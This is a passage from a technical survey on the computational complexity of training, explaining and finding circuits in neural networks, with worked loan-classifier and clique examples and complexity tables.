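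Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this rules out a running time of f(w) · N^o(w/log w). Here w also counts the output neurons. The bound holds for a single input, a single data point and neurons that apply the identity. So d, w and o together are no longer enough to make training FPT once the number of permitted values can grow, although the loss function in this proof differs from the error count of Ganian et al.

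### Few inputs and few outputs

The main open question is whether training is tractable when only d and o are small. In all their hardness proofs, Ganian et al. use either many inputs or many outputs, often with very simple architectures. They ask whether complicated architectures can also make training hard when d and o are constant.

The treewidth result already covers networks with one hidden layer. Such a network has a tree decomposition with one bag for each hidden neuron, containing that neuron and all d inputs and o outputs. Its treewidth is therefore at most d + o, so training is FPT in d and o. A hard case would need at least two hidden layers and large treewidth.

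With d and q fixed, each neuron can compute only a constant number of functions. For two binary inputs there are five: 0, x₁, x₂, "x₁ and x₂", and "x₁ or x₂". The algorithm has to assign these functions to the neurons in a way the connections allow, and no efficient method is known for arbitrary architectures. Ganian et al. expect that settling the question will require new techniques.

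## Explaining single predictions: the effect of depth and width

When a trained network rejects a loan application, the applicant may want to know which features were responsible. For networks with 0/1 features, greater depth is known to make one query of this kind harder, but only when comparing networks whose depths differ greatly. Limiting the width helps much more than limiting the depth, provided the neurons hold bits rather than real numbers.

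### Three queries on a loan classifier

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income (x₁ = 1) and also has savings (x₂ = 1) or a guarantor (x₃ = 1). A single neuron can make this decision by checking whether 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at least 3.

The answer to a minimum-change query is the smallest number of features that must be flipped to change the class. An applicant with all three features, (1, 1, 1), would lose the loan without the income, so the answer is 1. An applicant with none of them, (0, 0, 0), needs two changes.

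The answer to a minimum-sufficient-reason query is the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the class, whatever values the other features take. For (1, 1, 1), income and savings together guarantee approval, and so do income and a guarantor, but no single feature does. For (0, 0, 0), the missing income alone guarantees rejection.

Ordyniak and colleagues call a set of features a "contrastive explanation" if changing their values can change the predicted class, and an "abductive explanation" if their current values guarantee that class. Every abductive explanation shares a feature with every contrastive one, because otherwise we could change the class without changing any of the features that guarantee it.

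The third query asks for a feature's Shapley value, a concept from game theory. Let V(S) be the expected output when the features in S keep their values and the others take random ones. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · (V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. It is the average effect of fixing feature i if we fix the features one by one in random order. For the income of the applicant (1, 1, 1), with each random feature equally likely to be 0 or 1, the terms are as follows.

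| Features in S | V(S) | V(S) with income added | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| savings | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 |
| guarantor | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 |
| savings and guarantor | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |

The Shapley value of the income is 1/8 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/6 = 11/24. Savings and guarantor get 1/12 each. The three values add up to 5/8, which is the difference between this applicant's output, 1, and the average output, 3/8. Shapley values always add up to this difference, so anyone who can compute all of them under the uniform distribution can also count the inputs in class 1.

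### Complexity without a limit on the architecture

Barceló and colleagues determined the complexity of several queries for three kinds of classifier.

| Query | Decision tree | Single neuron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Check a given sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
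| Count the inputs in class 1 | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that an NP algorithm could solve if it could get the answer to any NP question in one step. Finding a minimum sufficient reason in a ReLU network is this hard because, even after guessing the right set of features, an algorithm must check that no values of the remaining features change the network's prediction.

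For a single neuron, we can rank the features by how much each contributes to the current class. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), the contributions are 2, 1 and 1. Flipping the top-ranked features is the best way to change the class, and holding them fixed is the best way to guarantee that it stays the same.

Counting is hard even for one neuron, because its weights can have many digits and the problem then includes counting knapsack solutions. If the weights are small enough to write in unary, counting takes polynomial time for one neuron but remains #P-complete for ReLU networks.

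A sufficient reason that contains no unnecessary features is easier to find than a smallest one. We start with all features and go through them in turn, dropping each one if the remaining features still guarantee the class. This takes d checks, one per feature. The result depends on the order of the checks. For (0, 0, 0), dropping income first leaves savings and guarantor, whose absence also guarantees rejection. Neither of these can then be dropped, so the method returns two features even though income alone is sufficient.

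### Changing few features in a shallow network

These hardness results hold even for a small, fixed number of layers, so Barceló and colleagues compare shallow and deep networks by parameterizing the minimum-change query by p, the number of features that may change.

Trying every set of p out of d features takes about d^p evaluations of the network, so the query is in XP at any depth. For 784 black-and-white pixels and p = 3, there are 80 million sets, and checking them all takes 80 seconds at a million evaluations per second. For p = 6, the search takes about ten years.

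There is probably no FPT algorithm for finding a small contrastive explanation, even for networks with one hidden layer. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that this problem is W[2]-hard in the size of the explanation for decision sets, which consist of if-then rules and a default class for inputs that match no rule. A network with one hidden layer can represent a decision set with one neuron per rule, so the hardness carries over.

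The earlier Dominating Set example, a path of five vertices, is an example of such a network. Each vertex is a feature and has a rule that assigns class 0 if neither the vertex nor any neighbour is chosen. The neuron for the first vertex is max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). If no rule applies, the network assigns class 1. The input with no chosen vertices has class 0, and the way to reach class 1 with the fewest changes is to choose a smallest dominating set. Here this takes two changes, such as choosing vertices 2 and 4.

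### A hierarchy of majority circuits

Barceló and colleagues compare networks of different depths using a variant of the W-hierarchy whose circuits contain only majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its incoming wires carry a 1, and several wires may come from the same source. A gate is large if it has more than a fixed number of incoming wires. The class W(Maj)[t] contains the problems that have a parameterized reduction to this question: given a majority circuit of constant depth with at most t large gates on any path, does some input with exactly p ones make the circuit output 1?

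Majority gates suit neural networks because they count, as neurons do. They can also replace OR and AND gates. For an OR of three wires, we add three wires from an input that is always 1. If one of the original wires also carries a 1, four of the six wires do, which is a majority. For an AND, we use the fact that only p inputs are 1. We copy each of its wires p + 1 times and add wires from unused inputs until the copies alone form the smallest possible majority. If one of the original wires carries a 0, the gate loses p + 1 ones, and the unused inputs can supply at most p, too few to restore the majority.

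By the main theorem, for every t ≥ 1, the minimum-change query with parameter p on networks with 3t + 3 layers is W(Maj)[t]-hard and belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7].

| t | Layers | Hard for | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | W(Maj)[1] | W(Maj)[10] |
| 2 | 9 | W(Maj)[2] | W(Maj)[13] |
| 11 | 36 | W(Maj)[11] | W(Maj)[40] |

The theorem requires short weights. The number of decimal digits in each weight and bias may grow only logarithmically with the number of neurons.

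### From circuits to networks and back

The hardness proof turns a circuit into a network. Each path in the circuit has at most t large gates but may have many small ones, and the number of layers must not depend on the number of small gates. A path passes through at most t + 1 groups of small gates. Each group depends on a bounded number of wires, so an OR of ANDs, which is two gates deep, can replace it. With the t large gates and one new output gate, the depth is t + 2(t + 1) + 1 = 3t + 3.

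Each majority gate then becomes two ReLU neurons. If s of its n wires carry a 1, the gate's output is

max(0, s − ⌊n/2⌋) − max(0, s − ⌊n/2⌋ − 1).

For n = 5, this is 0 for s ≤ 2 and 1 for s ≥ 3. The number of layers equals the depth of the circuit. Flipping p features of the all-zero input is the same as choosing an input with p ones, and one extra feature ensures that the all-zero input has class 0.

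The membership proof turns a network with ℓ layers into a circuit, in four steps:

1. Scale all weights and biases so that they are integers. Every neuron then outputs an integer between 0 and some bound B, and B threshold gates can replace it. The gates test whether the value is at least 1, at least 2, and so on, and their outputs add up to the value.
2. Change the inputs so that a 1 means "flip this feature", and add unused inputs so that flipping fewer than p features is also possible. This takes up to two more layers.
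3. Replace the weighted threshold gates with majority gates. A theorem by Goldmann and Karpinski does this with one more layer.
4. Remove negations, which majority gates cannot express directly. Since exactly p inputs are 1, the inputs other than xᵢ contain p ones if xᵢ = 0 and p − 1 if xᵢ = 1. A majority gate with suitable extra wires can tell these cases apart and so compute "not xᵢ".

The final circuit has at most ℓ + 4 large gates on any path. The first step requires the limit on the weights, because the bound B is polynomial in the size of the network for a constant number of layers but would be exponential with long weights. With 99 inputs, 99 neurons per layer and integer weights of up to 10, B for a six-layer network is 1,000^6 = 10^18.

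### Six layers against thirty-six

If all levels of the majority hierarchy differ, the theorem implies that the minimum-change query is harder for some deep networks than for shallow ones. For example, the query is in W(Maj)[10] for networks with six layers but is W(Maj)[11]-hard for networks with 36. In general, the theorem separates networks with 3t + 3 layers from those with 9t + 27.

A network with ℓ layers gives a problem in level ℓ + 4, and the proof of hardness for level ℓ + 5 needs 3ℓ + 18 layers. The result therefore does not separate six layers from seven, or even from 35. Under this assumption, a network with one hidden layer is provably easier to explain than networks with at least 24 layers. Networks of intermediate depth may or may not be harder.

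At least part of the gap comes from the proof technique. Fellows and colleagues, who introduced the majority hierarchy, showed that its first level equals W[1]. The theorem therefore gives only W[1]-hardness for six layers, while the decision sets above already give W[2]-hardness for two. Most of the extra layers come from rewriting the small gates.

Froese and colleagues prove a lower bound for positivity that rises by one level with each added layer. They have no matching upper bound, so this does not prove that positivity is strictly harder for any deeper network. Barceló and colleagues prove weaker lower bounds, but they can compare two depths because they also prove membership, which gives upper bounds.

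The separation covers only the minimum-change query. A higher level mainly makes it less likely that an algorithm much better than exhaustive search exists; exhaustive search itself takes about d^p evaluations at any depth. For queries about internal neurons, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) also find in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that keeping networks shallow does not remove the hardness.

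### Two neurons with long weights

Limiting the width does not help either if the weights can be long. Let s = 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 9x₃, and let a network assign class 1 if

−max(0, s − 14) − max(0, 14 − s) ≥ 0.

This holds only for s = 14. Starting from (0, 0, 0), some change leads to class 1 if and only if some of the numbers 3, 5 and 9 add up to 14, as 5 and 9 do. For arbitrary numbers, checking this is the subset sum problem, so the minimum-change query is NP-hard for networks with two hidden neurons.

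The FPT algorithm for verifying networks with few neurons does not help here, because with 0/1 features each activation pattern leads to an integer program instead of a linear program. But subset sum is hard only when the numbers are long, so the next case is a narrow network with very short numbers.

### Binarized networks and their thresholds

In a binarized neural network, every weight and neuron value is 1 or −1. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, study how hard it is to compute Shapley values for such networks. Without quantization, the problem is intractable even for a single sigmoid neuron with binary inputs.

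Each neuron of a binarized network checks whether at least R of its inputs equal their weights, which are each 1 or −1. R, called the reified cardinality, follows from the neuron's bias and normalisation. Marzouk and colleagues use the largest R in the network as their measure of sparsity.

Sparsity here means a small threshold R, rather than few connections. A neuron with 1,000 inputs and R = 2 counts as very sparse because it outputs 1 whenever at least two of its conditions hold. Without a bias, the same neuron would have R = 501, since more than half of its conditions would have to hold. Reaching R = 2 takes a bias of about 997, which keeps the neuron on for almost every input. Networks do not have such small thresholds by default, but Jia and Rinard showed that training can enforce them and that this speeds up verification.

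| Parameters | Complexity of computing Shapley values |
|---|---|
| depth | para-NP-hard |
| width | XP |
| width and R | FPT |

Computing Shapley values is #P-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. A 3-SAT formula can be encoded as such a network, in which each hidden neuron computes whether at least one literal of a clause is true, and the output neuron computes whether all clauses are true. The sum of the Shapley values then gives the number of satisfying assignments, which is #P-hard to compute.

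Computing Shapley values stays hard even when all thresholds are small. The output neuron in this proof has a threshold equal to the number of clauses, but we can instead let each hidden neuron detect a violated clause (R = 3) and let the output neuron detect whether there is at least one (R = 1). This network computes the negation of the formula, which only flips the sign of the Shapley values. Few layers and small thresholds are therefore not enough to make the computation easy unless the network is also narrow.

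### Turning a narrow network into a chain

The loan classifier can be written as a binarized network with two hidden neurons. One checks for an income, and the other checks for savings or a guarantor. Both have R = 1, and the output neuron has R = 2. (Whether "no" is written as 0 or −1 makes no difference here.)

Suppose we read the features one at a time and keep a counter for each hidden neuron. A counter stops when it reaches R. Here each counter is 0 or 1, so there are four states. If the features are uniformly random, the probabilities of these states change as follows.

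| Features read | Neither neuron on | Only "income" on | Only "savings or guarantor" on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| income | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| income, savings | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| all three | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The loan needs both neurons, so the average output is 3/8, as before. Each row is the previous row multiplied by a 4 × 4 matrix. Every feature has two such matrices, one for each of its values, and together they form a three-dimensional array, or tensor. The network becomes a chain of these tensors, one per feature, called a tensor train. Contracting the chain means multiplying its matrices together.

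To compute V(S), we use the matrix for the actual value of each feature in S and the average of the two matrices for every other feature. The formula for a Shapley value sums over 2^(d−1) sets S, but a set's weight depends only on its size. A second chain counts the features in S, so a single contraction of the combined chains computes the whole sum.

In a deeper network, only the first hidden layer takes the features as input, and its w neurons have at most 2^w joint outputs. We add a step that runs the later layers on each joint output and stores the results in a table, which then replaces those layers. Depth therefore adds only the time to fill the table. Marzouk and colleagues also describe a version that merges the layers one by one, starting from the last.

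The counters have up to (R + 1)^w joint states, and the running time is about R^w times a polynomial in the other quantities. A neuron's R never needs to be larger than its number of inputs plus one, so the running time is polynomial when the width is constant. With 784 inputs and ten neurons per layer, thresholds of about 392 give roughly 9 × 10^25 states, while thresholds of at most 3 give about a million.

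The contraction also runs well in parallel because processors can multiply neighbouring pairs of matrices at the same time. Each round halves the length of the chain, so 1,024 features take ten rounds. Marzouk and colleagues use the same method to compute Shapley values in parallel for decision trees, tree ensembles, linear models and linear recurrent networks.

We can also use the chain for the other two queries. For the minimum change, we store the smallest number of flips that leads to each state instead of its probability. Starting from (0, 0, 0), it takes two flips to reach the state with both neurons on. For a minimum sufficient reason, we store which sets of states the free features can reach. There are up to 2^((R+1)^w) such sets, so this query is also FPT in w and R together, though with a much larger function of these parameters. Ordyniak and colleagues have a general method for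 explanation queries on Boolean circuits with majority gates, which resemble binarized networks, but they apply it to decision trees, rule-based models and their ensembles.

### Input distributions

Shapley values depend on how the random features behave. The results of Marzouk and colleagues cover three families of distributions:

- independent features, such as the fair coin flips in the loan example
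- the empirical distribution, which picks a random row from a given data set
- any distribution that is itself given as a tensor train, which includes Markov chains and hidden Markov models

Tensor trains can describe features that depend on one another, and the running time then also grows with the size of the distribution's matrices. In all three cases, the features outside S keep the same joint distribution whatever the values of the features in S. Even if income and savings usually go together, fixing income at 1 does not make savings more likely. The theorem does not cover versions of the Shapley value that account for such dependence.

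### Why real-valued narrow networks stay hard

A binarized network of any constant width is easy to verify, unlike the width-4 ReLU networks in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* and in the work of Bournez and colleagues. We can use the chain to find which states of the first hidden layer are reachable, then look up their outputs in the table.

The difference arises because a real number can hold far more information than a bit. After the first hidden layer, a binarized network of width 4 is in one of 16 states, and any number of later layers can only map these states to one another. In a ReLU network, a single neuron can pass on 100 truth values as the digits of one number, which later layers can extract, so a table of its possible values would need 2^100 entries. Froese and colleagues also cite a result by He and Papakonstantinou that ReLU networks with unlimited precision are strictly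 more powerful than Boolean circuits.

Applying the same layers repeatedly produces a similar contrast. Four bits must return to an earlier state within 16 steps, so an algorithm can decide whether they ever reach a given target by running the layers until a state repeats. No algorithm can decide this for four real numbers.

Between these extremes, the size of the table depends on the precision. If each of the four neurons stores b bits, there are 2^(4b) states, which is 16 for one bit, about 4.3 billion for eight and 3.4 × 10^38 for 32. The table therefore becomes impractical at precisions far below the hundreds of thousands of binary places that the hardness proofs use.

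### "Why" and "why not" explanations for real inputs

The queries so far use yes-or-no features. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) instead explains predictions using the linear regions of a ReLU network. A "why" explanation describes the region containing the input as a set of inequalities. Running the network once identifies the region, and solving one linear program per neuron removes the inequalities that the others imply.

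A "why not" explanation requires an input with a different, specified output. The algorithm moves from region to neighbouring region until it finds one that contains such an input. It may find one in the first region, but in the worst case it has to search them all. A network with k neurons has up to 2^k regions, though far fewer if it has few inputs and layers.

The "why" explanation takes little computation because it does not have to be as general as possible. A network may give the same answer in many neighbouring regions, and the inequalities then include conditions that make no difference to the prediction. Removing those conditions would require checking the neighbouring regions, which is again a verification problem.

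## Finding circuits in networks of bounded depth or width

Explanations in terms of input features don't identify which parts of the network produced the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks. They look for circuits, which are small subnetworks that account for a particular behaviour. Finding a smallest circuit is hard even in networks with two hidden layers. It becomes tractable if the total number of neurons is small, at least when the circuit only has to account for the network's behaviour on a single input.

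### Sufficient for one input or for all

A circuit here is a subset of the hidden neurons. To run it, we set every other hidden neuron to zero and leave the weights and biases unchanged. The circuit is locally sufficient for an input if it gives that input the same class as the full network, and globally sufficient if it does so for every input.

The classifier |x₁ − x₂| − 1 from the first section assigns class 1 (an output of at least 0) if its two input bits differ. Its hidden neurons are a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₂ − x₁).

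| Input | Class | Smallest locally sufficient circuit |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | no hidden neurons |
| (1, 0) | 1 | a |
| (0, 1) | 1 | b |
| (1, 1) | 0 | no hidden neurons |

The only globally sufficient circuit consists of both neurons.

For a single input, an algorithm can try all 2^k subsets of the k hidden neurons and run the network once for each. This takes 2^k · poly(N) time. The search, like verification, is therefore fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in k, and hence in width and depth together. At a million evaluations per second, the search takes about a second for 20 neurons and about 36,500 years for 60.

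If the circuit may have at most s neurons, there are about k^s candidates, so the problem is in XP for the parameter s. Adolfi and colleagues determine whether an algorithm can avoid having s in the exponent of k.

### A clique as the smallest circuit

Adolfi and colleagues measure both the given network and the requested circuit by their number of layers, width, number of neurons, number of inputs and outputs, and largest weight and bias. Their reduction from Clique keeps nearly all of these quantities small.

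Given a graph and a clique size p, the network has one input x, which is set to 1, and two hidden layers. The first has a neuron max(0, x) for each vertex. The second has a neuron max(0, u + v − 1) for each edge, where u and v are the values of the neurons for its endpoints. An edge neuron is 1 if both endpoints are in the circuit and 0 otherwise. The output is the sum of the edge neurons minus (C(p, 2) − 1), and the class is 1 if the output is positive.

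A circuit with class 1 needs at least C(p, 2) active edge neurons. If it is limited to p + C(p, 2) hidden neurons, at most p of them are vertex neurons. But p vertices can have C(p, 2) edges between them only if they form a clique.

For p = 3 and the six-vertex graph from the section on shallow networks, the network has 6 + 7 = 13 hidden neurons and outputs 7 − 2 = 5. Vertices 2, 8 and 13 and their three edges form a circuit of six neurons with output 1. If we delete edge 8–13 from the graph, no triangle is left. Three edges then need at least four vertices, so the smallest circuit has seven neurons. In the full network, all 13 hidden neurons have the value 1, so their activations don't show which ones to keep.

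For a graph with n vertices and e edges, the quantities are as follows.

| Quantity | Given network | Requested circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Layers ℓ | 3 | 3 |
| Inputs and outputs | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Largest weight | 1 | 1 |
| Largest bias, in absolute value | C(p, 2) − 1 (for p ≥ 3) | C(p, 2) − 1 (for p ≥ 3) |
| Hidden neurons | n + e | p + C(p, 2) |
| Width | n or e, whichever is larger | C(p, 2) (for p ≥ 3) |

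Only the width and the neuron count of the given network depend on the size of the graph. The search for a smallest sufficient circuit is therefore W[1]-hard even if we combine all the other quantities into one parameter. (Adolfi and colleagues count the input as a layer, so their version of this network has four.)

The network has to be wide, since a narrow network with three layers has few neurons and the 2^k search would solve it. It also needs its second hidden layer, which makes each neuron's contribution to the output depend on which others are present. With one hidden layer and one output, each neuron adds a fixed amount to the output for the given input, regardless of the others. We can then preserve class 1 with as few neurons as possible by keeping those with the largest contributions until the output is positive.

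The exponent probably has to be larger than the reduction shows. The circuit size s grows like p²/2, so the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) rules out only a running time of f(s) · N^o(√s), while exhaustive search takes about N^s.

### Deep networks with few neurons per layer

Adolfi and colleagues do not settle the case where only the width of the given network is bounded. If the neurons hold few bits, the local search is easy. We can go through the layers in order and store, for every possible combination of the current layer's values, the smallest number of neurons that produces it. If each neuron has q possible values, there are at most q^w combinations, and each has at most 2^w continuations, one for each subset of the next layer. The running time is (2q)^w · poly(N), so the problem is FPT in w for fixed q.

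With real-valued neurons, each layer can multiply the number of combinations by up to 2^w, so the table can grow exponentially with depth. If the local problem is hard at constant width, a proof of hardness will have to use long numbers, as the width-4 verification proofs do.

### Removing and overwriting neurons

Researchers also test circuits by intervening on them. In an ablation query, the goal is to find the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the predicted class. In a patching query, the network runs on one input while some neurons are overwritten with the values they have on a second input. The goal is to overwrite as few neurons as possible and still obtain the second input's class.

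Adolfi and colleagues find the same divide for both queries and for clamping, which sets neurons to a fixed value. All three problems are W[1]-hard when the parameters are the number of layers and the number of neurons to change, and FPT when the parameter is the total number of neurons, or width and depth together.

The Dominating Set example, a path of five vertices, shows why patching is hard. The network has one input x, and its first hidden layer has a neuron max(0, x) for each vertex. The second hidden layer has a neuron max(0, 1 − T) for each vertex, where T is the sum of the first-layer outputs for that vertex and its neighbours. The network's output is 1/2 minus the sum of the second-layer outputs. At x = 1, every second-layer neuron outputs 0, so the network outputs 1/2. At x = 0, every second-layer neuron outputs 1, so the network outputs −4.5.

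Suppose we run the network on x = 0 and overwrite vertex neurons 2 and 4 with their value at x = 1. Every vertex now has an overwritten neuron in its neighbourhood, the second layer is zero, and the output is 1/2. Overwriting a second-layer neuron directly fixes only one vertex, and overwriting a vertex neuron next to it would do at least as much. The smallest patch therefore has the size of a smallest dominating set. This version even gives W[2]-hardness in the size of the patch, with two hidden layers and no weight or bias larger than 1 in absolute value. (The published proof states four layers including the input, but its construction lists five.)

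For ablation, we can make each second-layer neuron active only while all the vertex neurons in its neighbourhood are present, and make the output positive while any second-layer neuron is active. Removing vertex neurons 2 and 4 then switches off all five second-layer neurons.

### Checking every input

The problem of finding a globally sufficient circuit asks whether there exists a circuit that, for all inputs, gives the same class as the full network. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for 0/1 inputs, the same level as finding a minimum sufficient reason. The local version is only NP-complete, so a SAT or integer programming solver can be applied to it directly.

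The clique network also shows that the global version is W[1]-hard. Its only other 0/1 input is x = 0, where every circuit gives class 0, so the same circuits are sufficient globally.

The matching upper bound tries 2^k circuits on 2^d inputs. Adolfi and colleagues state it as FPT in the number of neurons, but they count the inputs as neurons. In the terms used here the parameter is k + d, and d is necessary. To see why, take the sum s = 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 9x₃ from the previous section, and let a network with three hidden neurons assign class 1 if

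max(0, s − 13) − 2 · max(0, s − 14) + max(0, s − 15) > 0.

For whole numbers this holds only at s = 14. Without its hidden neurons the network always outputs class 0, so the empty circuit is globally sufficient exactly when no subset of 3, 5 and 9 adds up to 14. Deciding this means solving the subset sum problem again, although k is only 3.

| Parameters | One input | All 0/1 inputs |
|---|---|---|
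| layers, inputs, outputs, weights, biases, circuit size | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard |
| hidden neurons k | FPT | coNP-hard for k = 3 |
| hidden neurons k and inputs d | FPT | FPT |
| width w | open | coNP-hard for w = 3 |

Real-valued inputs make the check easier, as they do in verification. Suppose the circuit's output must stay within a tolerance δ of the network's output on a polyhedron of inputs. We can place the network and a circuit of j neurons side by side and treat them as one network with k + j neurons, which has at most 2^(k+j) activation patterns. Summed over all circuits, this gives

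Σ C(k, j) · 2^(k+j) = 6^k

patterns, with two linear programs for each, so k alone is enough. Ten neurons need about 121 million linear programs, or a day and a half at 1,000 per second.

### Quasi-minimal circuits

Adolfi and colleagues also look for easier goals. A sufficient circuit is quasi-minimal if it contains at least one neuron whose removal makes it insufficient. For a single input, finding one takes polynomial time at any depth and width.

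The algorithm puts the neurons in some order and removes them from the front. The full network is sufficient, so if the empty circuit is not, then at some point removing one more neuron must change the class. Binary search finds such a point with about log₂ k evaluations.

In the clique network, suppose the order starts with the vertices 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21. Removing the first six neurons changes the class, and so does removing the first three. Removing only the first does not, but removing the first two does. After these four evaluations, the algorithm returns a circuit of 12 neurons, with vertex 2 as the breaking point, although the smallest circuit has only six neurons.

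So quasi-minimality constrains a circuit's size only a little. It does identify a neuron that matters in the context of the circuit, which may be enough for a researcher who wants a place to intervene. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines stronger notions and illustrates them with six components whose values are combined by XOR: v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and v₆ = 0. The result is x₂.

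| Notion | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some component breaks the circuit | all six |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any nonempty set of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit works | v₁ |

Hadad and colleagues give v₁ to v₅ as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but that circuit is already locally minimal. For n components, their algorithms need on the order of log n checks to find a quasi-minimal circuit and n² to find a locally minimal one.

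If adding components never breaks a sufficient circuit, a single pass that drops every unnecessary component ends in a subset-minimal circuit. The clique network has this property for x = 1 because none of its weights is negative. The pass can still miss the smallest circuit. It ends with the triangle in the order above, but with at least seven neurons if it drops the edge 8–13 first. The W[1]-hardness therefore comes from requiring the smallest circuit, and it remains even where subset-minimal circuits are easy to find.

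### Certified circuits in small vision models

Hadad and colleagues check circuits with α,β-CROWN. They stack the network and the circuit as described above, but certify one candidate at a time instead of enumerating them all. A circuit passes if its output stays close to the network's throughout a region around the given inputs. They compare this with the usual test on sampled inputs, using the same greedy search for both. The components are neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other data sets.

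| Data set | Sampled: components | Sampled: robust on the region | Certified: components | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits are all robust by construction and only slightly larger than those from the sampled search, but the sampled search takes less than a second. Hadad and colleagues also compute a lower bound on circuit size. They collect small sets of components whose removal breaks every circuit, then find the size of the smallest set that shares a component with each of them. In some runs, the greedy search found a circuit that matched this bound, which proves that the circuit was as small as possible. The worst case is still exponential, and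 they acknowledge that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models.

### From perceptrons to transformers

Adolfi and colleagues prove their results for plain feedforward networks, also called multi-layer perceptrons. They point out that these networks are part of transformers, the architecture behind language models, and suggest using their framework to compare how demanding interpretability queries are across existing and future architectures.

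The 2^k search also works on transformers, since it only has to run the model, but there are too many circuits to search. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Even if each component is a whole head, there are 2^144 circuits, about 2 × 10^43, and including the 36,864 hidden neurons in its feedforward layers would add many more. Such models are also wide relative to their depth, and the hardness results hold even when the number of layers is bounded, so having few layers does not make the problem easy.

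The lower bounds apply less directly to transformers. If we ignore normalisation, a transformer whose attention heads contribute nothing could hold the vertex neurons in one feedforward block and the edge neurons in the next. A method that finds smallest circuits in every transformer would then have to solve Clique. This does not show that circuits in a trained language model are hard to find, because training may never produce such wiring.

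Later work mostly avoids the exact problem. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) defines a transformer circuit as a minimal set of edges, then replaces the yes-or-no choice for each edge with a real number, which partly avoids the search. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which looks for sufficient circuits in neural models constrained by maps of real brain wiring, reports the best circuit sizes it found without claiming to have proved them minimal. It also notes that sufficient circuits are generally not unique, so overlap with a single reference circuit is a poor measure of success. Likewise, in the clique network, each clique of size p in the graph gives a different smallest circuit.
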